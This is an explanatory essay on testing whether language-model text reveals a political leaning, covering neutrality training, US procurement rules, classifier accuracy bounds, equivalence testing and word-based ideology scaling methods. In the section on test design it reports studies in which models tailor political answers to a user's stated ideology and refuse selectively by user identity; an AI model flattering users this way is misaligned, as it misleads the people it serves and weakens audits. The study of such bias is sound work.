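# Whether a classifier can detect political ideology in text from a language model

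## The aim of politically unidentifiable text and where it comes from

Politically unidentifiable text is writing that doesn't let a reader tell whether its author is on the left or the right. Some companies now train their AI chatbots to write this way. In November 2025, the American company Anthropic set out how it wants its chatbot, Claude, to handle politics. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Anthropic wants Claude to avoid seeming either conservative or liberal, and that it partly trains for this by rewarding answers the company considers neutral.

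The aim covers anything an observer can infer from the text, including what the text doesn't assert. Researchers can therefore test it by using a classifier, a program that assigns texts to categories, to label the text as left or right. If the aim has been met, the classifier should do no better than chance.

### Language models and their training

A language model is a program that computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next in a text. To write, it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's billions of numerical settings until it predicts a huge collection of human writing well. The model can then reproduce political leanings in that writing without anyone having chosen them. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* traces the leftward lean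 of mainstream chatbots partly to this stage, naming Reddit, whose users lean left, and Wikipedia as leading sources of training text.

After the first round of training, the model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant, so developers train it further. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the better-rated ones more likely. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes a variant that needs no human raters. Researchers first list traits, such as a habit of looking at things from many perspectives. Claude generates messages relevant to a trait, writes several answers to each, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. A second program, the preference model, learns from these rankings to score answers, and the researchers then train Claude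 to favor answers that score well.

Neutrality training is a form of this later training that rewards politically balanced answers. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, dates Anthropic's use of it to early 2024. The company also uses a system prompt, standing instructions that apply to every conversation, to direct Claude to offer no unsolicited political opinions, avoid persuasive rhetoric and use neutral terms. Claude should also be able to pass what Anthropic calls the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing a political view so well that people who hold it would accept the description.

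Such training can only act on differences that the rater notices. If the rater overlooks a difference in slant, meaning a consistent tilt towards one side, both answers get the same score and the training does not favour the balanced one. The training can also add political signals. The Decoder quotes a line about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions" as something a rewarded answer might contain, and takes it as a sign that Anthropic is moving Claude towards current political demands in the United States. If that reading is right, the training shifts the political signal rather than removing it.

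### Why developers and governments want it

Developers have a commercial reason, which Harvey (2025) describes in *Can AI Describe Your Politics Better Than You Can?* as a matter of trust: people who think a chatbot is secretly pushing them towards certain views will stop using it, or will keep using it and absorb the bias without noticing. This affects a large number of conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations on the company's consumer app, while requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%. Any slant that reaches users therefore comes mostly through explanations, summaries and help with research, where a rule against stating opinions has little effect.

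Political pressure is the other reason. According to Brookings, the issue gained public attention when Google's Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of the American Founding Fathers and of Nazis, which drew a conservative backlash against "woke" technology. Roytburg recounts that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. The pressure has continued. In *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) describes a speech on December 1, 2026 in which Vice President JD Vance warned that the people building AI will push their politics into its answers, a complaint Molloy regards as a con.

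The Decoder considers it likely that this pressure produced the aim, though it notes that Anthropic does not make the link. The dates only partly support this explanation, because Anthropic began training its models for even-handedness more than a year before the federal order on the subject. Roytburg's article carries a correction on this point. The order may still explain why the company publicised its work when it did.

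President Donald Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14319, on July 23, 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under the order, which does not regulate the private market, federal agencies may procure only large language models (LLMs) that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires truthful answers to factual questions and an acknowledgement of uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user has asked for those judgments or can readily find them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed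 to comply and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays to take the model out of service.

The order falls well short of requiring politically unidentifiable text. It bans intentional encoding, so it does not cover a slant that the model picked up by accident from its training text. It also lets a vendor satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosure, for example by publishing the system prompt or evaluation results, so a model with an openly declared lean might pass. The order lists unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among the concepts that make up DEI in AI. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* objects that the order in effect defines bias by the government's own position on contested issues. A model that avoided only the listed concepts would be easier to place politically, because their absence would suggest which side it favors.

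The main implementing rule is a memorandum of December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing policies and to set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate them. At a minimum, agencies must request four things from a vendor:

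- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, the system or the data
- guidance for users
- a channel for complaints

Under the memorandum, an agency that wants more assurance may ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". It sets no minimum score for a model. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum lapses two years after it was issued unless the Office extends it.

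Agencies have since carried it out in different ways. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory department-wide purchasing policy in response to the memorandum. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon followed on October 20 with template contract language and a reminder that compliance is compulsory. By contrast, the final contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the GSA made these changes after commenters objected. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers. The government may run automated assessments of a model for bias and for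 "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend the model's use at any time.

The GSA clause took effect on October 19, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the agency planned to add it to its schedule contracts on November 6, and formal rulemaking, with publication in the Federal Register, is still to come. The order and the memorandum remain in force in late 2026, but the wording that binds a vendor depends on which agency is buying.

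### Classifiers, accuracy and chance

An automated assessment of "ideological content" usually relies on a classifier to recognise it. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 speeches, half by Democrats and half by Republicans, and gives the classifier 800 of them, labelled by party. A simple classifier gives each word a weight based on how much more often one party uses it. It then adds up the weights of the words in a new speech and predicts the speaker's party from the total.

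The other 200 speeches stay out of training and serve as the test, because a flexible program can memorise its training examples, including incidental details such as a speaker's home town, and score almost perfectly on them without learning anything that applies to new speeches. Detection accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly, so 140 correct labels out of 200 is 70%.

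That figure is meaningful only when compared with the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. With two equally common classes, the chance level is 50%. If 160 of the 200 test speeches came from Democrats, a program that answered "Democrat" every time would score 80% while detecting nothing, so researchers usually balance the classes or report the baseline. Random guessing on 200 balanced speeches will score between about 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so a score of 54% on such a test is not enough to show that a classifier detects anything.

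A researcher can also classify text without training a classifier, by instructing a language model to label it as left or right. The researcher still needs to check the method against texts with known labels. Text from a chatbot is harder to check because a chatbot belongs to no party, so no record shows whether a label is right. A formal test has to define what counts as correct.

### No opinion, equal treatment and no signal

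People use the word "neutral" for at least three properties of a model, and a model can have one without the others.

The simplest version of the aim is that the model states no political opinion. When Brookings researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025, Gemini consistently declined to answer, saying that an AI has no political beliefs, while most of the others answered after being prompted once or twice more. Such refusals reveal little about the rest of a model's writing. Anthropic argued in 2024 that models acquire biases throughout training, so a developer that trains a model to disclaim opinions only when asked is training it to appear more objective than it is. A model's stated opinions and its choice of sources can even lean in opposite directions. The Brookings researchers found that Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited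 only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, yet its quiz answers leaned left.

Equal treatment is a different property, and observing it takes at least two answers. Testers use paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in their political side. Harvey gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then to argue that it weakens it. Anthropic's published test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Other AI models grade the answers on whether both sides get equal depth and engagement, whether the answer acknowledges counterarguments, and whether the model refuses. A model could argue both halves of every pair equally well and still use one party's vocabulary when a user asks an ordinary question about health insurance. A chatbot could also treat users unequally without showing a political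 lean in any single answer. For example, it might give self-described liberals a long, balanced summary and self-described conservatives a short, balanced one. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a different standard of fairness, under which equal shares of each side should approve of the answer.

The remaining property is that the text carries no recoverable political signal, so that nobody who has only the text can do better than chance at guessing a side. Take an invented answer to a user who asks about a new voter ID law:

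> I don't take a position on this law. It requires voters to show photo identification at the polls. About 200,000 registered voters in the state have none, and many of them are elderly or poor. Civil rights groups have gone to court over the law, citing the state's history of voter suppression.

Most American readers would place the answer's author on the left, even though it states no opinion and every sentence in it could be true. The facts are those that opponents of such laws bring up, the only people who act in it are the law's critics, and "voter suppression" is the critics' term. An equally accurate answer might have mentioned that the state issues the card free of charge, that most voters support the requirement, and that a local court recently convicted a man of voting in his brother's name. Readers would likely place that version's author on the right. A classifier trained on enough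 labelled examples of each kind could learn to separate them. The opening disclaimer would not prevent this, because it fits both versions equally well.

Anthropic wants Claude not to come across as conservative or liberal, which requires text without a detectable political signal. The test the company published with this aim measures equal treatment, as do the prompt pairs that the Office of Management and Budget offers agencies as an example. A model could score well on either and still reveal a political leaning in the voter ID answer.

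## How the aim becomes a measurable test

A test for political signal can be a guessing game. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose between a source of left-wing texts and a source of right-wing texts. A classifier then receives one text from the chosen source and predicts which source it came from. If every text is as likely to come from one source as from the other, no classifier will be right more than half the time in the long run. The more the sources differ, the higher the best possible score, and a standard result in statistics gives the exact relation.

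### The best possible score

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains this result for telling human writing from AI writing, but it holds for any two sources of text. Let L(x) be the probability that the left source produces a text x, and R(x) the probability that the right source produces it. The best rule for a classifier given both exact probabilities would be to answer "left" when L(x) is larger and "right" when R(x) is larger. The classifier would still make mistakes, because the right source sometimes produces a text that the left source is more likely to produce.

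Take an invented case in which every text is an answer about a voter ID law, and the two sources differ only in how often they use two phrases:

| Phrase in the answer | Left source | Right source |
|---|---|---|
| "voter suppression" | 30% | 10% |
| "election integrity" | 10% | 30% |
| neither | 60% | 60% |

The best classifier labels a text "left" if it contains the first phrase and "right" if it contains the second, and guesses if it contains neither. Forty percent of the texts contain one of the phrases, and the classifier labels 75% of those correctly. It labels 50% of the rest correctly, so its overall accuracy is 60%.

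Total variation distance summarises the difference between the two columns in one number. To get it, add up the gaps between the columns, ignoring their signs, and halve the sum. Here the gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the distance is 0.2. When the two sources are equally likely,

best possible accuracy = (1 + total variation distance) / 2

which gives 60% again. At a distance of 0 the sources are identical and the best accuracy is 50%. At a distance of 1 they have no text in common and a perfect score is possible. As Schnell stresses, this limit comes from the sources and the kind of evidence, and a cleverer classifier cannot get past it. More evidence can raise it. A longer text contains everything in its own opening paragraph, so giving the classifier the whole text never makes the best score worse.

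Nobody knows L(x) and R(x) for real political writing, so testers use the formula in reverse, working from a classifier's error rate to a minimum distance between the sources. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) gives the rule that this distance is at least 1 minus twice the error rate. If a classifier reaches 70% accuracy, its error rate is 30% and the distance is at least 0.4. The distance could be larger, because a better classifier might exist.

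The result also depends on who chooses the questions. Schnell points out that an interrogator who can pick each question based on earlier answers has at least as good a chance of detecting the ideology as a judge who only reads a finished text. A model's politics might be easy to identify when it writes about abortion but impossible to identify on interest rates. A score therefore applies only to the prompts used, and a developer could lower it by choosing uncontroversial ones.

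### What to compare a model with

The game assumes two sources with known labels. A chatbot's text has no such label, so the tester has to decide what will stand for left and right, and there is no obvious standard. Schnell observes that human prose has no single common distribution, since a mathematician, a schoolchild and a novelist write differently. Writing also varies within each political side. A union leaflet and a law professor's opinion column may both be on the left but share very little vocabulary. Testers have used four kinds of comparison, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

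Human writing is the most direct choice of reference. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compares text from language models with two sets of 1,000 two-word phrases, each set far more common in the congressional remarks of one US party than in those of the other. Reference texts like these define "left" and "right" independently of the model, because real partisans wrote or spoke them. But neither party produced the model's text, so accuracy is undefined and the tester can only say which side the text resembles more.

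That resemblance is informative only if the reference texts suit the text under test. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) describes a regression trained on congressional speeches from 2015–2016 to predict how liberal or conservative each legislator was. Its predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.849 on congressional data withheld from training, but the correlation was 0.225 on television news segments that people had labelled. A chatbot's answer, with its headings and bullet points, is probably no closer to a speech in Congress than a news broadcast is. A score in the middle could therefore mean that the chatbot's text is balanced, or that the classifier does not work on chatbot prose.

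A tester can avoid that mismatch by having the same model write for each side. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) did this in *Clash of Languages* with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, they asked the model for ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten neutral ones. Separate programs turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its content. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the supporting and opposing passages, and used it to place the neutral ones on a scale from −1 to +1. Because one model wrote all thirty passages, general differences between chatbot and human prose do not affect the placement.

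The drawback is that the scale has no fixed meaning outside the model. If a model writes a strong case for gun control and a weak case against it, the midpoint between them lies on the side of gun control, and a "neutral" passage that mildly favours gun control will land on that midpoint. Amayuelas and colleagues use their scale to measure how consistently a model holds a position. They do not present it as running from left to right, and they designed it so that swapping the names of the two poles changes none of their conclusions.

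Paired prompts compare how a model handles subjects on opposite political sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects that play similar roles in political debate, such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to argue for and against each. This can show that a model praises one president more warmly than the other, or that it writes a thinner argument for one side.

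The guessing game works poorly for these pairs because a classifier could tell an essay on Obama from an essay on Reagan by the name alone. Even without the names, it could use the wars and laws mentioned. The researchers therefore score each answer for its rhetoric and framing and for its helpfulness, then compare the scores. Any bias that affects both answers equally cancels out.

The game fits best when the model receives the same question from a user who claims to be a progressive Democrat and from one who claims to be a conservative Republican. The classifier then guesses from each answer which user received it. Every answer has a true label, so accuracy and chance have their ordinary meaning. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, notes that developers' own tests tend to vary the slant of the prompt and leave out the user's political identity.

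Current models would do poorly in this version. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the user, the models answered more like Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. One sentence claiming the user was a conservative Republican cut this to 14–43%, while the matching progressive sentence raised it to 85–93%. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports the same direction of change in every model it covers, and the user's stated ideology had more influence than any other biographical detail. These experiments used survey items and ratings, so they show that the content of the answers shifts, but not how easily a classifier could recover the user's side from ordinary prose.

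Refusals can also reveal a political side. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, and counted refusals as results. On abortion, Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else. In that experiment, a reply from Claude that took any position was therefore good evidence that the user was conservative. A tester who discarded refusals as missing data would lose this signal.

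A model can pass this test while leaning heavily to one side. If it gave every user the same left-wing answer, the classifier would score exactly 50%. Comparison with human texts is also difficult, because even a prompt that mentions no politics can affect which way the answer leans. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no information about that person, the models chose the option preferred by Democrats in 75% of cases. Some of the lean testers find in default answers may therefore be an adjustment to a presumed left-wing user.

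Of the four, only the comparison with human texts addresses Anthropic's stated aim, which concerns how a model comes across to readers. It is also the most vulnerable to mismatched reference texts. A strong case that a model's ideology is undetectable would combine this comparison with reference texts from the model itself and a test across users.

### Passing as either side

A model's own left and right texts are good references only if the model can write convincingly for both sides. The ideological Turing test, which Anthropic wants Claude to pass, measures that skill. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in a 2011 blog post, *The Ideological Turing Test*. He wanted an experiment to settle the economist Paul Krugman's claim that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed to join five liberals with social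 science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among five libertarians.

The judges must not know the writer's politics beforehand. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian blogger who had tried to argue as a liberal reports that more readers thought the attempt failed than succeeded. The blogger attributes this partly to readers being on their guard because they knew the writer was a libertarian. For the same reason, a tester of chatbots should hide which company's model wrote each text.

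*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a larger, blind version run by Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols. They asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because", and assigned the openings at random, so about half of the writers had to pretend. Another 746 people each read 16 of the statements and judged whether each was real or fake, with a bonus for correct answers. These readers did no better than chance, and were no better at spotting impostors on their own side than on the other. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The statements were short, though, and readers could not ask questions, which Caplan's chat room would have let them do.

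Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, scored imitations by agreement instead of guessing. They collected arguments for and against Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism from 600 people in the UK. Half of the arguments went against the writer's own view. An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with arguments from their own side. About 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, about 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. Before the arguments were rated, the researchers rewrote them all in the first person and removed sarcastic remarks about opponents. This was sensible for a study of understanding, but it also removed clues that a classifier could have used.

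Both experiments test whether a writer can pass as a member of a given side. In terms of the guessing game, the two sources are real conservatives and people imitating them, and a good imitator makes the distance between the sources small. Political unidentifiability instead requires text that favours neither side. If asked for conservative essays, a model that passed the ideological Turing test perfectly would write ones that any classifier could place on the right, which would be the correct result for that test. The test does not measure what the model writes when nobody has asked for a side.

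### Balance on average and balance in every text

A model that can write for both sides could also look neutral by alternating between them. Scoring each text helps separate that case from real neutrality. The score s(x) is the logarithm of L(x)/R(x), the ratio of the text's probability under the left reference texts to its probability under the right ones. It is positive when the text is more typical of the left, negative when it is more typical of the right, and zero when it is equally typical of both. In the voter ID example, an answer with "voter suppression" scores log 3, or about 1.1, one with "election integrity" scores about −1.1, and one with neither phrase scores 0.

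The aim could then mean either that s(x) averages zero over the model's texts (the weak condition) or that s(x) is near zero for almost every text (the strong condition). Only the strong condition matches Anthropic's aim. A model that wrote "voter suppression" in half of its answers and "election integrity" in the other half would meet the weak condition exactly, but a reader who saw any one of its answers would have good grounds for placing the author on one side. A model that used neither phrase would meet both conditions.

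A model whose neutral passages average out at the midpoint of the scale may still write many that fall elsewhere. In the experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues, 88% of the variance in where neutral passages fell on the scale was among passages with the same model, language and topic. Most of this variation came from the wording of the prompt, and it persisted when the researchers removed the randomness from the model's choice of words. Because individual passages vary so much, the researchers draw their conclusions from averages.

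In their check against human judgement, the classifier also did better on averages than on single passages. On single passages, its scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.31 to 0.37, while human raters correlated with one another at 0.64. On averages for whole topics, its correlation with the raters rose to between 0.51 and 0.77. A tool like this can provide reasonable evidence about the weak condition, but it is much less suited to the strong one, which depends on scoring individual texts well.

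To test the strong condition, a tester needs to choose a band around zero and report what share of texts falls outside it. The true probabilities are unknown, so the tester has to use a classifier's estimates instead. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of left and right texts gives a 60% probability that a text is from the left, the estimated score is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The prompts also need to be political, and the answers need to address them. Otherwise, a model could meet the strong condition by producing only texts that score close to zero, such as recipes or refusals that give no reason.

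### Many texts from one model

If the best classifier is right 52% of the time on a single text, which corresponds to a distance of 0.04, one text gives an observer almost no evidence about its source. But observers often have more than one text. To test this case, the experimenter tosses the coin once and draws many independent texts from the chosen source. The classifier labels each text separately, and the majority label is its final answer.

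| Independent texts | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 100 | about 66% |
| 1,000 | about 90% |
| 2,500 | about 98% |

The classifier's expected lead over half correct grows in proportion to the number of texts, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number. With 2,500 texts, the classifier will label about 1,300 correctly, with a standard deviation of 25. It needs more than 1,250 for a majority, which is two standard deviations below the expected count.

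Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues prove the general version for human and machine writing in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). The distance for a collection of independent texts rises towards 1 as the collection grows, however small the distance for one text. The number of texts needed for a given level of reliability is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the single-text distance, so halving the distance quadruples the number. At 51% accuracy per text, a majority vote would need about 10,000 texts to be right 98% of the time.

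The paper's example is a social media account, where anyone who suspects a bot can collect all its posts. Text from a chatbot is at least as easy to collect. One user may see only a handful of political answers in a month, but a newspaper, a regulator or a competitor can request thousands. However, the figures assume that the texts are independent. A thousand answers to the same question contain much less evidence about a model's general lean than a thousand answers to different questions, so a test should cover a wide range of questions.

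Accumulation also means that what counts as "near zero" in the strong condition must depend on the number of texts. If a model scores 0.08 on every answer, each answer alone would move an observer from even odds to 52% in favour of the left. After a hundred independent answers, the scores add up to 8, and the collection is almost 3,000 times as probable under the left reference texts as under the right ones. By contrast, each answer from the model that alternates between "voter suppression" and "election integrity" points to a side, but the average approaches zero as answers accumulate, so an observer with the whole collection finds no lean.

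### When a classifier finds nothing

A score near 50% can mean that the text carries no signal, that the classifier missed the signal, or that the sample was too small to show it.

The experiment by Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols shows how easily a classifier can miss a real difference. After hundreds of human readers had failed to tell real statements from fake ones, the researchers tried computer programs. Several did no better than the readers, including random forests, a common method that combines many decision trees. Then the lasso, a form of regression, gave the right answer about 70% of the time, which means the distance between real and fake statements was at least about 0.4.

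Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, states that a classifier's failure to exceed 50% is no evidence of a small distance between two sources unless there is reason to think the classifier is close to the best possible. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* sets a looser standard and suggests treating two sources as similar if none of the classifiers tried finds a large difference. How reliable that conclusion is depends on which classifiers the tester tried. The tester can check a classifier by adding a slight, known slant to some texts and seeing whether the classifier finds it. If it cannot, its score of 50% on the model's ordinary text means very little.

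Sample size is a separate problem. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), one of the most widespread misreadings in science is to report a statistically non-significant difference as "no difference". A score of 52% on 200 texts is consistent with guessing, but the classifier's true accuracy could easily be 57%.

The remedy is an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The tester first decides how large a departure from chance would matter, for example 2 percentage points. The test then assumes that the true accuracy lies outside the range from 48% to 52%, and the data must rule this out on both sides. The lower limit is needed because a classifier that is reliably wrong has also found a signal, since the tester can reverse its answers. At the usual 5% level, the model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the accuracy lies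 entirely inside the range. Where texts have no true label, as in the comparison with human writing, the tester can apply the same test to the share of texts that the classifier labels left. This shows that the labels are balanced, but as with the weak condition, a model that alternates between left and right can still pass.

About 2,400 texts are enough for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2 points. But with that many texts, a model with no signal would pass the equivalence test only about one time in four, because the observed accuracy would have to fall within about a third of a point of 50%. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a formula for planning the sample size. Adapted to a single accuracy figure, it requires about 6,800 texts for a model with no signal to have a 90% chance of passing. The texts must be independent, and a developer who wanted to test several topics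 separately would need that many for each.

Even a pass only puts an upper limit on the accuracy of the classifier used. A larger sample won't help if that classifier can't detect the signal, so a convincing test needs both enough texts and several strong classifiers.

Researchers also have to choose the margin by judgment, because statistics cannot determine it. Tomek and colleagues say that it depends on the context and on the consequences of acting on the result, and that researchers should state and justify it. For political text, the main consideration is how many answers an observer is likely to have. A margin of 2 points is reasonable if the observer reads one answer, and perhaps if they read a hundred. It is far too wide if they collect 2,500, because they could then identify a model at the edge of the margin 98% of the time. Cutting the margin to 1 point would raise the number of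 texts in the test from about 6,800 to about 27,000.

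## Recovering party from word choice

Economists and political scientists were building classifiers for political text long before chatbots existed, to learn where newspapers, parties and legislators stood without reading everything they produced. Their methods all assume that people on the same side tend to choose the same words, but differ in where the labels come from and how they account for chance.

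### Newspaper slant from congressional phrases

The US federal tax on the property of people who have died is called the "estate tax" or the "death tax". Conservative opponents of the tax coined the second name, and the Republican Party trained its members to use it. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) used contrasts like this to measure the slant of 433 American daily newspapers. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the ratio was only 1.3 in The Washington Times, which readers rate as more conservative.

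The researchers started with counts from 2005 of how often each member of Congress used each two- or three-word phrase and how many articles in each newspaper contained it. Congress produces millions of distinct phrases, so they first dropped those that newspapers almost never use, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and those that newspapers use constantly. For each remaining phrase they computed a chi-square statistic, which is large when the parties use the phrase at different rates and there are enough uses to rule out chance. They used this instead of a simple ratio of the two parties' counts because a ratio would have put a phrase that one Republican said once at the top of the list. They kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length, 1,000 in total.

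Each member of Congress also gets a number y, the share of the vote in that member's district or state that went to George W. Bush in 2004. For each phrase p, the researchers fit a straight line that predicts how large a share of a member's listed phrases it makes up:

share of p = a(p) + b(p) × y

The slope b(p) is positive if members from more Republican places use the phrase more. A newspaper's slant is then

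slant = Σ b(p) × [f(p) − a(p)] / Σ b(p)²

where f(p) is the phrase's share in the newspaper and the sums run over all 1,000 phrases. With a single phrase, the formula reduces to (f − a)/b, which reads the line backwards: it gives the value of y at which a member of Congress would use "death tax" as often as the newspaper does. With many phrases, those with the steepest slopes count most. The result estimates how Republican the newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

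This estimate is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, its correlation with their true y was 0.61. The square of that is 0.37, so if the estimate is as noisy for newspapers as for politicians, about 63% of the variation in measured slant is noise. The scale also has no neutral point. It can place the Post to the left of the Times, but it cannot show that either newspaper, or a chatbot, is unbiased.

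The researchers left out one newspaper, the Chicago Defender, because it was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. A large share of its counts came from the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts a liberal speaker in Congress. In a newspaper founded for Black readers, the phrase mostly reflects what the newspaper covers. A chatbot that answers a question about the civil rights movement could get a left-wing score for the same reason.

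### Wordscores

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced Wordscores, a simpler method that compares new texts with reference texts whose positions the researcher already knows. Its British example uses the 1992 Labour, Liberal Democrat and Conservative manifestos as reference texts, with positions taken from expert surveys, and the same parties' 1997 manifestos as new texts.

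Suppose that "choice" appears 10 times per 10,000 words in reference text A and 30 times per 10,000 words in reference text B. A reader who sees the word, and knows only that it came from one of the two, should put 25% on A and 75% on B. If A has position −1 and B has position +1, the word's score is the average of these positions, weighted by the probabilities:

0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × (+1) = +0.5

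The score of a new text is the average score of its words, counting each word every time it occurs. The program doesn't use grammar or meaning, so Laver and colleagues could also apply it to German manifestos.

The main difficulty is interpreting the scores. All texts use words such as "the" and "of" at similar rates, so those words score near the middle and pull every new text's score towards it. Laver and colleagues correct for this by stretching the new texts' scores until their standard deviation matches that of the reference texts. This makes sense for comparing one election's manifestos with those from the previous election. For a chatbot, though, it would make a batch of nearly identical, balanced answers look as far apart as the Labour and Conservative parties. Without the stretching, even a strongly partisan answer might score close to zero.

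The choice of reference texts matters just as much. Laver and colleagues recommend texts that use the same vocabulary in the same context as the new ones, cover the whole range of positions, and contain as many different words as possible. They advise against using manifestos to score speeches, even speeches by the same politicians. The estimates also become less certain as texts get shorter. The British manifestos run to between 10,000 and 30,000 words, while speeches are shorter and a typical chatbot answer is shorter than a speech.

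### Wordfish

Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts*, estimated party positions without reference texts. Their method, Wordfish, needs only a table of how often each word occurs in each document. They applied it to German parties from 1990 to 2005.

Riesch (2025), in *Wordkrill*, sets out the model step by step. It treats the count of each word in each document as a random draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The expected count of word j in document i is λ(i, j), where

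log λ(i, j) = α(i) + ψ(j) + β(j) × θ(i)

The term α(i) accounts for the document's length, and ψ(j) for how common the word is. θ(i) is the document's position, and β(j) is how strongly the word's use depends on that position. If the other terms are equal, a word with β = 1 should appear about 7.4 times as often in a document at +1 as in one at −1. A word like "and" should have a β near zero.

All four sets of numbers are unknown, so the program starts from rough values and improves them in repeated rounds. In each round, it holds the word values fixed and estimates the document values, rescales the positions to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and then holds the document values fixed and re-estimates the word values. It stops when the numbers barely change from one round to the next.

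The output is a set of documents arranged along a line with unlabeled ends. The researcher must decide what the line represents from the words with the largest β. Riesch warns that the line may reflect topic, style or even dialect instead of political position, and that a single line may be too simple. Small collections of documents also cause problems. *Fightin' Words* lists strange results from such methods, including "pornographie" as the word Wordfish ranks most typical of the German left and "motorway" as a Labour word under Wordscores.

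If a tester ran Wordfish on a mixture of chatbot answers and party speeches, it would probably separate the chatbot's text from the politicians', because their styles differ so much. Running it on one chatbot's answers to one question would avoid that problem. But Wordfish finds only the largest difference among the documents, so even if that difference is not political, there could still be a smaller one that is.

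### Partisanship as an observer's belief

These three methods place a newspaper or a manifesto on a scale. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) instead measures how easily someone could tell the two parties apart. Suppose an observer knows exactly how often each party uses every phrase, and starts out thinking a speaker is equally likely to be a Republican or a Democrat. Partisanship is the probability that the observer would assign, on average, to the speaker's true party after hearing a single phrase.

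Let R(j) be the probability that a Republican chooses phrase j, and D(j) the probability that a Democrat does. After hearing j, the observer's belief that the speaker is a Republican is

ρ(j) = R(j) / [R(j) + D(j)]

This is the same calculation that Wordscores makes with two reference texts. Partisanship averages the belief in the true party over both parties and all phrases:

π = ½ Σ R(j) × ρ(j) + ½ Σ D(j) × [1 − ρ(j)]

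It equals 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common.

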